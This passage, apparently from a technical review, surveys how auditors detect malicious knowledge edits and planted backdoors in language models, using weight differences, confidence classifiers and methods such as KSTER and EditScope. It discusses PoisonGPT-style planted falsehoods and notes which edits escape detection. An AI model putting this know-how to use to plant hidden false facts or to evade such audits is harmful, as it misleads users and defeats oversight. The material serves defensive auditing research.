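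Subtraction compares two models entry by entry, so they must have the same architecture and store their parts in the same order. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the order can differ even in a model that behaves exactly like the original. The entries of an MLP's long activation vector have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them and rearrange the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's output. The weight difference then becomes large in every direction. Choosing the wrong reference has a similar effect. The base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, for example, share an architecture, but their weights differ throughout. An auditor who finds changes everywhere should rule out both explanations before inferring that the publisher retrained the model.

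If the two models line up, the changed matrices suggest which editing method was used. A single changed matrix with a rank-one difference fits ROME, and several changed matrices in neighbouring layers fit MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The rank of the difference should also show how many facts were edited.

That count relies on Sun and colleagues' assumption that no edited key is a combination of the others. They consider this safe because keys have thousands of entries, but it looks less safe when several edits concern the same subject, because their measurements show that a key depends almost entirely on the subject. Two false claims about the same drug would have nearly parallel keys, and the second singular value could be too small to distinguish from rounding error. The rank is therefore better treated as a minimum number of edits.

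### Recovering the subject

Sun and colleagues' method, KSTER (KeySpaceReconsTruction-then-EntropyReduction), finds the edited subjects first, then the edited statements. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 as an attack on privacy. In their scenario, a developer edits personal data out of a model and publishes the new version, and anyone who has both versions can work out what the developer wanted to remove. They also propose using the method for auditing, so that regulators and outside organisations can check that an update contains only the corrections its publisher claims. Half of their experiments suit auditing rather well because they use CounterFact, whose edits insert falsehoods.

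KSTER starts from the row part of the update. The ROME formula, ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), contains the subject's key k, but C⁻¹ has distorted it. Multiplying by C removes the distortion:

ΔW C = r kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of the result is a multiple of the key. In the toy edit, C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the first row of ΔW was (0.4, 1.6). Multiplying that row by C gives (0.4 × 4, 1.6 × 1) = (1.6, 1.6), which is 1.6 times the key k = (1, 1). The second row is still zero.

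The auditor next looks for the subject whose name matches this direction. For each candidate, the auditor puts the name into a generic sentence, runs the sentence through the reference model, and records the activation in the edited layer at the name's last token. This activation is an approximate key. For a single edit, the candidate's score is the absolute cosine similarity between that key and the recovered direction.

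Suppose one candidate in the toy example has the key (1, 0.9), which is close to the true key, and another has (0.2, 1). The first scores 0.999 and the second 0.83. If the auditor skipped the multiplication by C and compared the keys with the raw row (0.4, 1.6), the two scores would swap and the wrong candidate would rank first.

The generic sentence works because the key barely depends on the prompt beyond the subject's name. The researchers put ten names, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, into ten sentences about topics such as birthplace, religion and employer. More than half of the attention in Llama 3 8B stayed on the tokens of the name, and the activations for a given name were very similar in all ten sentences. In the main experiments, they used "The mother tongue of [subject] is" for every edit, regardless of its topic. Four other sentences worked about equally well.

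### Several subjects at once

For a batch of N facts with keys Kₑ and shifts R, the MEMIT update is ΔW = R Kₑᵀ(C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying this by C doesn't obviously cancel anything. It does once the formula is rewritten with the identity

Kₑᵀ(C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + KₑᵀC⁻¹Kₑ)⁻¹KₑᵀC⁻¹

in which I is the identity matrix. To check it, multiply both sides by I + KₑᵀC⁻¹Kₑ from the left and by C + KₑKₑᵀ from the right. Both sides become Kₑᵀ + KₑᵀC⁻¹KₑKₑᵀ. The update times C is then

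ΔW C = R(I + KₑᵀC⁻¹Kₑ)⁻¹Kₑᵀ

so each row is a mixture of the edited subjects' keys.

Singular value decomposition of this matrix yields N directions that span the same space as the keys. A single direction generally blends several subjects, so the auditor can't match the directions to names one at a time. KSTER instead measures how much of a candidate's key lies in the whole space:

score = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

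Here the columns of V are the N strongest directions. A key that lies entirely within the space they span scores 1, and a key at right angles to that space scores 0. The auditor takes the N candidates with the highest scores.

This can work only if the edits fill a small part of the available space. In the two-dimensional toy example, two edits would fill the plane and every candidate would score 1. Real keys are much longer. In GPT-2 XL they have 6,400 entries, so a random direction would score only about √(100/6,400) = 0.125 against a batch of 100 edits. The keys of real subjects have more in common than random directions do, so unedited subjects will score higher than 0.125, but edited subjects can still score well above them.

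MEMIT changes several layers, but KSTER uses only the lowest of them. The weights below that layer are unchanged, so the reference and suspect models produce the same keys at that layer.

AlphaEdit requires a small variation. The rows of its update are already mixtures of keys multiplied by P, the matrix that removes the directions preserved knowledge uses. So the auditor leaves the weight difference as it is and multiplies each candidate's key by P before scoring it. Sun and colleagues prove that the part of the key that P removes leaves no trace in the weights, so nobody can recover it from the difference.

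They also prove that the method finds exactly the edited subjects under certain conditions. One condition is that these subjects' keys lie closer to the recovered space than any other candidate's key, by some minimum angle. Only experiments can show whether real models meet this condition, so an auditor can't rely on the theorem alone.

### How often KSTER finds the subject

The researchers edited GPT-J and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts. The edited facts came from the first 2,000 entries in the dataset, and the candidate list contained the subjects of those entries. KSTER found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in every combination of model, method, dataset and batch size.

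They also tested a baseline that uses only the two models' outputs. It puts each candidate into the generic sentence, measures how much the next-token prediction differs between the models, and picks the candidates with the largest differences. The table shows the percentage of edited subjects each approach found in batches of 100 edits.

| Model and method | CounterFact, weights | CounterFact, outputs only | zsRE, weights | zsRE, outputs only |
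|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95 | 88 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 96 | 86 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 99 | 68 | 99 | 69 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 99 | 45 | 99 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 94 | 59 | 98 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | 95 | 51 | 99 | 55 |

Access to the weights clearly helps with large batches in the two newer models. It helps much less in GPT-J, where the baseline still found at least 86%. With ten edits the baseline did better, finding between 70% and 98%. Sun and colleagues attribute its decline to overlapping changes in the output, which become harder to separate as more edits are added.

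A malicious editor may well plant only one fact, as in PoisonGPT. In the experiments with single ROME edits, KSTER identified the subject of all thirty edits, five for each combination of model and dataset. The baseline, which compares the two models' answers, identified 29. For single edits, there is therefore hardly any evidence that examining the weights identifies the subject better than comparing answers. Both methods can identify the subject only if its name is on the list.

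The researchers also tested a model edited repeatedly between releases. After ten batches of 100 edits, KSTER still found at least 95% of the edited subjects from the total difference in weights. This is less impressive than the results for one batch, because random guessing would also have done better. If the list still had about 2,000 names, half of them would have been correct, so random guessing would have found 50% of the subjects, compared with 5% for one batch of 100.

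### Recovering the statement

An auditor who knows that an edit concerns the Eiffel Tower may still not know whether it changed the tower's location, height or architect. KSTER's second stage tries to find out by prompting both models about the subject in many ways. It uses their outputs rather than the weight difference, and it relies on edited models producing planted facts with unusually high confidence.

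The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For each candidate prompt, the auditor computes the entropy before the edit (in the reference model) and after it (in the suspect), and then

score = (H before − H after) / H after

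Suppose the edit changes the city where the model places a little-known band. For the edited prompt, entropy might fall from 3.0 to 0.1, for a score of 2.9 / 0.1 = 29. For a prompt about the band's record label, it might fall from 3.0 to 2.5, for a score of 0.2. Dividing by the later entropy raises the score most when the new prediction is nearly certain. A fall from 5.0 to 2.0 scores only 1.5, although it is slightly larger than the fall from 3.0 to 0.1.

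The score could be less reliable for famous facts. If a model already assigns a very high probability to Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower, its entropy is low and can't fall by much. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the edited prompt scores only 1, and another prompt that the edit affected by accident could easily score higher.

Sun and colleagues compiled 1,000 candidate prompts, mostly from the two datasets. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the true prompt ranked first, in the top five or in the top twenty after a batch of 100 MEMIT edits.

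| Model | CounterFact: first / top 5 / top 20 | zsRE: first / top 5 / top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50 / 92 / 99 | 32 / 61 / 83 |
| Llama 3 | 51 / 81 / 94 | 33 / 57 / 76 |
| Qwen2.5 | 47 / 86 / 97 | 8 / 29 / 55 |

On CounterFact, an auditor who reads the top twenty prompts for each subject will nearly always see the right one. Results are much weaker on zsRE, where the prompts are questions rather than sentences to complete, and the researchers attribute this to the more complex syntax. The right prompt was sometimes harder to recover with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, it appeared in the top twenty 87% of the time for Llama 3 on CounterFact and 42% of the time for Qwen2.5 on zsRE.

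They also report that the five highest-ranked prompts are close in meaning to the true one, with an average similarity of at least 0.78 in these tests. That measure seems too lenient to be useful, since Qwen2.5 reached 0.78 on zsRE even though the true prompt was among the top five only 29% of the time.

The reference model helps surprisingly little at this stage. A naive method that uses only the suspect model and picks the prompts with the lowest entropy had the true prompt in its top twenty 92 to 99% of the time on CounterFact. KSTER's advantage is mainly in its first guess, which was right about half the time, compared with about a third for the naive method.

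When both stages succeed, the auditor can get the original answer from the reference model and the planted one from the suspect. Sun and colleagues measured recovery of the original answer, which is what matters for privacy. Their first guess was correct for 32 to 35% of the CounterFact edits and 7 to 28% of the zsRE edits. For CounterFact, the original answer was among the first twenty guesses for 74 to 81% of edits.

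### Two kinds of failure

The true prompts that KSTER ranked low on Llama 3 fell into two groups. In the first, the true prompt ranked between 6th and 100th. For example, for an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the true prompt ranked 17th, behind prompts such as "The headquarters of Anaal Nathrakh is in". According to Sun and colleagues, the model treated the band as something with a location, like a company or a piece of software, so the edit made its predictions more certain for many kinds of prompts completed by a place.

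This kind of failure would probably matter little to an auditor. The wrong prompts at the top of the ranking also have places as answers, and the suspect model may well complete several of them with the planted place. The auditor would then learn which false place the editor had planted, but not the exact wording of the edit.

In the second group, the true prompt ranked between 700th and 1,000th, close to the bottom of the list. The researchers call these confused edits. The intended change conflicted with the statistics in C, so the edit raised the probability of the new object but left the model less certain overall. If entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is −0.2, and the true prompt ranks below every prompt that the edit didn't affect.

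The measure fails completely here, but an auditor who has both models can look for answers that changed rather than answers that became more certain. Once the auditor knows the subject, asking both models all 1,000 questions about it takes little compute. Confused edits may also be less common among malicious edits than in these experiments, since an attacker who tests the result would have reason to discard an edit that produces low-confidence answers.

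### The list of candidates

KSTER always returns N names, so if the true subject isn't on the list, the auditor gets wrong names rather than an empty result. The only warning would be an unusually low top score, and the algorithm sets no threshold for what counts as low.

However, a list can be very long. Sun and colleagues extended theirs from 2,000 names to 10 million with names from the film database IMDb. The share of subjects found in batches of 100 MEMIT edits fell by at most three percentage points, for example from 99% to 96% for Llama 3 on CounterFact. The true subjects were still on the list, so the experiment shows that KSTER copes with many wrong names, but not how often a real auditor's list would contain the right one. The added names also came from the film industry, while many edited subjects in CounterFact are places, companies or works, so 10 million company names might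 have caused more confusion.

An auditor can test a long list of names, because each name needs only one short run through the lower part of the reference model. The auditor can also store the keys and reuse them for every suspect copy of the same model that was edited at the same layer.

Whether the list includes the edited name depends largely on the subject area. A hospital could list every approved drug and most diseases, which would cover many harmful medical edits. A school would find it harder to list everything a history tutor might discuss. Even a complete list of people would have missed the edit in PoisonGPT, whose subject was a description rather than a name. The auditor could add descriptions to the list, but the number of possible descriptions is unlimited.

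The results also depend on the list of prompts. When the researchers extended it from 1,000 to 10,000 with prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top-twenty figures on CounterFact fell by no more than two points. They describe the loss as no more than 2% in general, but on zsRE the figure fell from 76% to 72% for Llama 3 and from 63% to 52% for Qwen2.5.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on lists as a limitation and suggest that later methods might use gradients to search for the subject directly. Such a method would make audits much easier, but it would also make it easier to extract personal data that a developer had tried to delete.

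### The other assumptions

KSTER also needs the matrix C, which the editor computed and the auditor has to estimate. The auditor can do this with little text. The researchers normally used 100,000 samples from Wikipedia, but for MEMIT the results levelled off at about 100 samples, whether from Wikipedia or from two other text collections. For AlphaEdit, ten samples were enough.

Part of the explanation may be that an editor has to invert C, which magnifies errors in rarely used directions, whereas an auditor only multiplies by it. In the toy example, suppose the auditor estimates the first entry of C as 3 instead of 4. The recovered row becomes (1.2, 1.6) instead of (1.6, 1.6), but its cosine with the true key is still 0.99.

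A more serious assumption is that the auditor knows which editing method the attacker used and with what settings. For the three methods in these experiments, an auditor could try both versions of the calculation, with C and with P, and see which produces higher scores. The derivation doesn't cover other ways of changing weights, or updates disguised with decoy subjects.

The comparison also requires the original weights. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, call this a strong and often unrealistic assumption, particularly when a developer deletes personal data at someone's legal request, because the old version is then typically no longer available. They are also presenting a rival method that doesn't need the original. Their objection is weak for a copy of a popular open model, since the original usually stays online. It is much stronger for a model that a publisher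 fine-tuned privately and released only in its final form, because the public base model is then only an approximate reference.

### Reading the change without a list

KSTER uses only the row side of the weight difference. The column side reflects the planted object, and an auditor may be able to read it using the model's vocabulary instead of a list of names.

Petrowitsch and colleagues do this for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. For each matrix that adds its output to the token's vector, they take the four strongest column directions of the weight difference. They multiply each direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers. This matrix needs estimating only once for each base model. They then apply the model's output layer to the result, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should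 score near the top for at least one direction.

With the best version of that matrix, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The researchers had to know the word in advance to compute this score. A real auditor would have to notice the suspicious word among sixteen lists of tokens per layer, two for each direction because its sign is arbitrary.

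Nobody has yet shown that this works for knowledge edits, but a single ROME edit looks promising. It changes one matrix by one column direction, so the auditor would have only two lists to read, and "Rome" or "Gagarin" might appear near the top of one of them. Youssef and colleagues trained models to name the planted object from the edited matrix, and the models usually could, which is some indirect support. But ROME searches for any output vector that produces the new object after passing through all the remaining layers, and such a vector needn't resemble the object's name.

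Other methods interpret weight differences less directly. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for activations that align unusually closely with the strongest directions of the difference. In commercial instruction-tuned models, they found a focus on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. Both methods seem better suited to broad changes in behaviour than to one altered fact.

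When the difference contains more than the edit alone, an auditor also needs to know what harmless differences look like. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tuned versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so such a ranking mostly reflects the base model. Khilar corrected for this by measuring each token against several clean fine-tuned versions. In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the corrected ranking placed "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Without the correction, the method recovered nothing.

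## Looking for an edit without the original weights

When a developer has deleted the original weights or never published them, an auditor can still question the suspect model, record the activations and probabilities behind its answers, and examine its weight matrices.

Researchers have looked for traces of editing in all of these places. Checks on answers and activations test one fact at a time, so the auditor needs a list of facts to test. Methods that examine only the weights don't need this list, but the auditor must know other things about the edit in advance.

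### Testing one fact at a time

Models tend to state edited facts with unusually high confidence. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained a classifier to use this difference in confidence. Given a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the classifier predicts whether the model's answer comes from its original training or a later edit.

It bases the decision on the hidden state, which is the vector that the last layer produces at the last token of the prompt, and on the model's 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that combines many small decision trees into a weighted vote, turns these numbers into a decision. The top ten probabilities alone usually worked almost as well as the top 1,000, so an auditor could run a version of this check through an online service that reveals only ten.

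The researchers made 1,000 edits with each of four methods in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used MEND and MALMEN, which train a second neural network to compute the weight change. They kept only the edits that also changed the answer to a reworded prompt. They gave the classifier only reworded prompts, because an auditor wouldn't know the editor's exact wording. For training, it needed only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts for each combination of model, method and dataset.

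The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that really were edits) and recall (the share of edits that the classifier flagged). The test sets contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, so a classifier that guessed would score about 50.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
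| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

The classifier works well on ROME and fairly well on MEMIT, but its worst result on MEND is hardly better than guessing. MEND makes the model more confident about unedited facts too, which removes most of the contrast between them and the edited ones. Leaving out the hidden states raised the worst MEND score from 53.6 to 73.0. That version caught 91.5% of the edits, but its precision of 60.7% implies that it also flagged about 59% of the unedited facts.

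An auditor who doesn't know which facts were edited can't train a classifier on the suspect model's own edits. The researchers therefore also trained the classifier on edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and tested it on edits to instruction-tuned versions of those models. The F1 score was 91 to 95 for ROME and 71 to 79 for MEMIT. When the training and test edits also came from different datasets, the scores were 83 to 91 for ROME and 70 to 77 for MEMIT. For MALMEN, the score fell as low as 6.8, so the classifier missed more than nine in ten edits.

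Transfer between related models is probably the most useful of these results, because the auditor needs only a public model related to the suspect one. However, the training and test edits always came from the same editing method, and a real auditor has to guess which method the editor used.

### False alarms

Real models don't contain equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. In a balanced test, the share of unedited facts that the classifier wrongly flags is

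false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, precision was 91.2% and recall 90.2%, so the false-alarm rate was 8.7%. If an auditor tests 10,000 facts in a model with one planted falsehood, the classifier has a 90% chance of flagging the falsehood, but it will also flag about 870 ordinary facts. There would be about 140 false alarms at the rate for zsRE, and about 2,000 at the rate for MEMIT edits on CounterFact.

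Edits are harder to tell from unedited facts that have the same object. In another test, the researchers matched every edited fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", with an unedited fact that had the same object, such as "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the F1 score fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact.

The auditor could discard every flagged answer that is true, but this requires a reliable source of correct answers. With such a source, the auditor could find the falsehood by checking the model's answers directly, without the classifier. The classifier seems more useful after somebody has noticed a wrong answer. It can then help show whether the answer is an ordinary mistake from the training data or the result of a later edit, a use that *Has this Fact been Edited?* proposes.

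### Telling harmful edits from updates

An edit that is correctly detected may be a harmless correction. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish harmful edits from factual updates. They edited 1,157 statements into four models, the largest being Llama 2 13B. The statements were factual updates, misinformation, offensive replies, biased claims or dangerous advice. They also included 275 questions about things they hadn't edited.

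They trained eight classifiers to sort the questions into these six classes. Five used the model's hidden state. The other three used BERT, a small language model, to process the text of the question and answer, and two of these also used token probabilities. The average F1 score was 0.745 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best classifier misclassified about 14% of the questions.

Li and colleagues consider this promising, but the classifiers may have learned to recognise topics rather than edits. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer scored between 0.72 and 0.82, about as well as the others. One editing method, UnKE, failed almost completely on GPT-2 XL, where the planted answer appeared 1.4% of the time both before and after editing. A classifier using hidden states still scored 0.81 in that case.

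Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits also leave traces. A simpler explanation for their result is that a question about a religious group looks different from one about a footballer's position, whether or not anyone has edited the answer.

Li and colleagues' tests on unedited models support the simpler explanation. Their published figures imply that in 20 of 24 such tests, the classifier recognised fewer than 30% of the questions as unedited, and they acknowledge this high error rate. An auditor who applied these classifiers to a clean model would usually conclude that somebody had edited most of it. The study is weak evidence about the edits most relevant here because they didn't test ROME or MEMIT.

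A more basic limitation of all these classifiers is that they can check only the facts an auditor thinks to test. The classifier trained on ROME edits might well have flagged PoisonGPT's answer about the first man on the moon, but only if the auditor had asked about it.

### Reading the planted object from a matrix

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues call the need for a list of suspected facts "highly impractical". Their method EditScope looks for the planted object in the weights instead. In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed and the prompt changes. EditScope keeps the prompt fixed and changes one weight matrix, so the matrix becomes the input. It works as follows:

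1. Make hundreds of edits whose content is known, each in a fresh copy of the model. Save the edited matrix from each copy along with the planted object.
2. Add five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and give them random vectors. These meaningless tokens serve as the prompt every time.
3. Put one of the saved matrices into the model, feed in the five tokens and compare the model's prediction with the planted object. Adjust the other weights in one layer so that the object becomes more likely, but leave the edited matrix unchanged. Repeat this with the other saved matrices.
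4. Put the suspect matrix into the trained model and read the prediction.

For example, one training matrix might come from an edit that makes a model give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The model should respond to the five meaningless tokens with "English", although the input mentions neither Darrieux nor languages.

Youssef and colleagues think this works mainly because edited models overfit to the planted object, giving it far too high a probability. The trained layer then only has to learn to draw out an object that the matrix is already strongly biased towards. Training worked best in the edited layer or in a single earlier layer. Accuracy fell as they trained layers further beyond the edit.

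They trained the model on 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested it on 300 matrices covering the same relations and 330 covering 11 new relations. The table shows how often the model named the planted object, as a percentage averaged over five training runs. r-ROME is an improved version of ROME.

| Model | ROME, familiar relations | ROME, new relations | r-ROME, familiar relations | r-ROME, new relations |
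|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

These results are impressive because the method doesn't need the subject, the relation or a list of prompts. EditScope also identified over 99% of the objects that MEND planted in the two GPT models, even though the classifier for individual facts did poorly on MEND. EditScope was less consistent on MEMIT and failed on AlphaEdit.

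The test on new relations is easier than it sounds because different relations can share objects. Many CounterFact relations have cities as their objects, including place of birth, place of death and company headquarters. A model that learned to recognise "London" from edits about headquarters could recognise it again in an edit about a place of death. CounterFact has only 749 different objects, so 600 training edits could include many of the common ones.

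Youssef and colleagues also tested EditScope on edits based on Yago, a database with more varied relations, such as who founded a hotel chain or directed a film. Accuracy fell only slightly. But the test was split by relation, so it doesn't show whether EditScope can output an object that was missing from its training edits. A version trained on cities, languages and companies might not produce "Gagarin". An auditor could reduce this risk by including many kinds of objects in the training edits, although that again means guessing what the editor might have planted.

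Sun and colleagues object that this approach can't reconstruct the editing prompt or the original output. They are right about the prompt, because you can't tell from "Rome" alone whether the edit concerned the Eiffel Tower or somebody's birthplace. They are less fair about the output, because the paper they criticize also presents a separate technique that often restores the original answer.

Knowing the object still narrows the search considerably. An auditor who has identified "Gagarin" as the object could ask the suspect model thousands of questions about people and examine the ones it answers with his name. There should be few, and most will be about Soviet spaceflight. The search would help much less with "English" or "London", which are correct answers to very many questions.

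### Where the training matrices come from

Youssef and colleagues assume the auditor doesn't have the original matrix, but every training matrix in their experiments is that matrix plus one known edit. Whoever prepares the training data therefore seems to need the original, and anyone who has it can simply subtract it from the suspect matrix to isolate the edit.

An auditor without the original weights could add the training edits to the suspect model instead. Every training matrix would then contain the unknown edit as well as a known one, and training would reward naming the known object and ignoring the unknown one. This could make the unknown object harder to read. A better option may be a public relative of the suspect model, which worked for the fact-by-fact classifier. However, EditScope depends on small differences in one matrix, so it may be more sensitive than the classifier to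 other changes in the weights. Youssef and colleagues trained and tested it on edits to the same original model, so their results don't show whether it would work with a relative.

EditScope may be more useful to an auditor who does have the reference weights. KSTER, the method from the previous section, finds the subject by comparing the weight difference with a list of names, while EditScope finds the object without a list. For a ROME edit to GPT-J, the auditor could use KSTER to identify the Eiffel Tower and EditScope to identify Rome, and then guess the relation fairly easily.

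### Predicting the relation

Youssef and colleagues also tried to identify the relation from the edited matrix. They compressed each matrix to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the matrices vary most. A simple classifier, trained on 50 edited matrices per relation, then chose among a fixed set of relations, such as mother tongue, employer or place of death. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

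| Relations to choose from | Random baseline | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |

With 30 relations, the classifier is still about seven times better than the baseline on Llama 3, but it is wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The matrix contains some information about the relation, but not enough to rely on. The task may be hard partly because CounterFact includes several similar relations. With 15 relations, accuracy on Llama 3 was 44% for CounterFact and 74% for the more varied Yago relations.

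Youssef and colleagues suggest that auditors limit the classifier's choices to the relations they expect a malicious editor to target. A hospital might test only for changes to doses, side effects and approved uses. This would raise accuracy on those edits, but the classifier would also assign one of those relations to an edit about something else.

### Similar rows

EditScope and the relation classifier both assume the auditor already has an edited matrix. To find one without a reference copy, the auditor can check whether the rows of a matrix are unusually similar.

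The rows of a rank-one update are all multiples of a single row, so each one points either in that row's direction or the opposite one. In the GPT models, more than 80% of the rows in a ROME update pointed the same way. Adding such an update pushes most rows of the original matrix in one direction and makes them more alike.

For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If an update adds (2, 2) to both, they become (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a similarity of 0.92. If it adds (2, 2) to the first row and subtracts (2, 2) from the second, they become (3, 2) and (−2, −1), with a similarity of −0.99. In a matrix with thousands of rows, an update that adds a vector to half the rows and subtracts it from the other half creates about as many similar pairs as opposite pairs, so the average similarity hardly changes.

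Youssef and colleagues measured the average similarity over all pairs of rows. In the original GPT-2 XL matrix it was 0.00009. Editing raised it to about 60 times that value for the relation with the smallest effect and more than 175 times for the relation with the largest (twin cities). In GPT-J, editing raised the average to between about 8 and 27 times its original value. The edited averages are still tiny, at most about 0.018, but they were easy to distinguish from those of unedited matrices in other layers. An auditor of a GPT model could therefore compute one number per layer and look for the outlier, without a reference copy or any training.

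The check doesn't work on Llama 3. About half of the rows in its updates pointed in each direction, and the average similarity stayed close to zero. A normal value for Llama 3 is therefore almost no evidence of whether somebody has edited the model.

### Unstable outputs

Output instability is a somewhat better signal on Llama 3. It measures how often a model's continuations change as the auditor removes the strongest singular components of a matrix. Editing raised the average number of distinct continuations from 1.36 to 1.84 on Llama 3 and from 1.37 to 2.46 on GPT-J. The count could range from 1 to 16 because Youssef and colleagues tested the full matrix and fifteen reduced versions of it.

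The likely reason is that the edit is concentrated in the strongest components, so removing them changes an edited matrix more than an ordinary one. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98). In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77. In Llama 3 the highest similarity for any component was 0.37, for the second strongest, so the edit must be spread over several of them.

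The figure for GPT-2 XL suggests a shortcut that might be worth testing. If the strongest component of the suspect matrix is nearly identical to the edit, an auditor could use that component in place of the weight difference and search for the subject as KSTER does. This would probably fail on Llama 3, where the strongest component had a similarity of only 0.20 to the edit.

Instability is hard to calibrate as a test for editing. The averages compare an edited matrix with its original, which this auditor lacks, so the auditor has to decide whether 1.84 is high for that layer of that model. Other layers offer some guide, but their normal values may differ. Youssef and colleagues report the difference between the averages rather than a threshold with known error rates, so it isn't clear how often the test would flag a clean matrix.

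### What the auditor has to know

Most of these methods depend on information the researchers had because they made the edits themselves. The auditor has to know the suspect model's family and have a copy suitable for making training edits. The auditor also has to guess the editing method, because a classifier or an EditScope model trained on ROME edits may not recognise edits made with another method. For the weight-based methods that need training, the auditor must also know which matrix to examine.

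Of these, the model family is usually the easiest to identify, since the published files specify the architecture and publishers normally name the base model. The method and layer are harder, but an auditor may be able to guess them, because public editing tools come with default settings for popular models and an editor without much expertise may well use those defaults.

If the edited layer is unknown, an auditor of Llama 3 8B could train a separate version of EditScope for each of its 32 layers. That would produce 32 words, and at least 31 of them would be meaningless if the model contained a single ROME edit. EditScope cannot report that a matrix is clean, because it is trained only on edited matrices. The auditor would first need another test, such as one for output instability, to narrow down the layers.

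The main EditScope experiments also used matrices with exactly one edit. If a matrix contained several edits, the method could at best identify one object at a time, and the auditor wouldn't know how many others remained.

### Newer and larger models

The two papers by Youssef and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues also tested one with 13 billion, but their classifiers didn't work reliably on clean models of any size. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of EditScope on newer or larger models.

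Row similarity, relation prediction and output instability were all weaker on Llama 3 (2024) than on GPT-J (2021). EditScope held up much better, although it too was less accurate on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than on the older models. With only four models, it is hard to tell whether these differences reflect the models' age, size or design details.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about the fact-by-fact classifier, which relies on high confidence in edited facts. It compares the probability an original model gives to the true answer with the probability an edited model gives to the planted one. On GPT-2 XL, the average was 0.045 before a ROME edit and 0.87 after, a gap of 3.8 standard deviations, which makes edited facts very easy to distinguish. On Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 0.00002 before and 0.0002 after, a gap of only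 0.34 standard deviations.

If edited facts overlap this much with ordinary ones in newer models, a classifier based on confidence could be close to useless on them. But the Llama probabilities are suspiciously low. Holmov and colleagues report that the edits succeeded, and a model that gives the planted answer should assign it a probability far above 0.0002. A measurement problem, such as scoring the wrong first token of the answer, may explain part of the result. The finding is a good reason to repeat the classifier experiments on newer models, but it doesn't show that the classifier would fail.

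An auditor can run a small version of this test before relying on any of these methods. They could plant a few dozen harmless edits in a public model from the same family and count how many the method finds, which would give a rough detection rate for that family. Running the method on unedited copies would give a rough false-alarm rate. If the method misses most of the planted edits, then finding nothing in the suspect model is very little evidence that the model is clean.

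## When the edit is spread out, disguised or covered by noise

Each method for reading an edit relies on some regularity in how editing changes the weights. An edit that lacks this regularity can be unreadable even when the weights have obviously changed. An editor can cause this unintentionally, because some methods researchers developed to make edits cleaner also make them harder to read.

### Edits spread over several matrices

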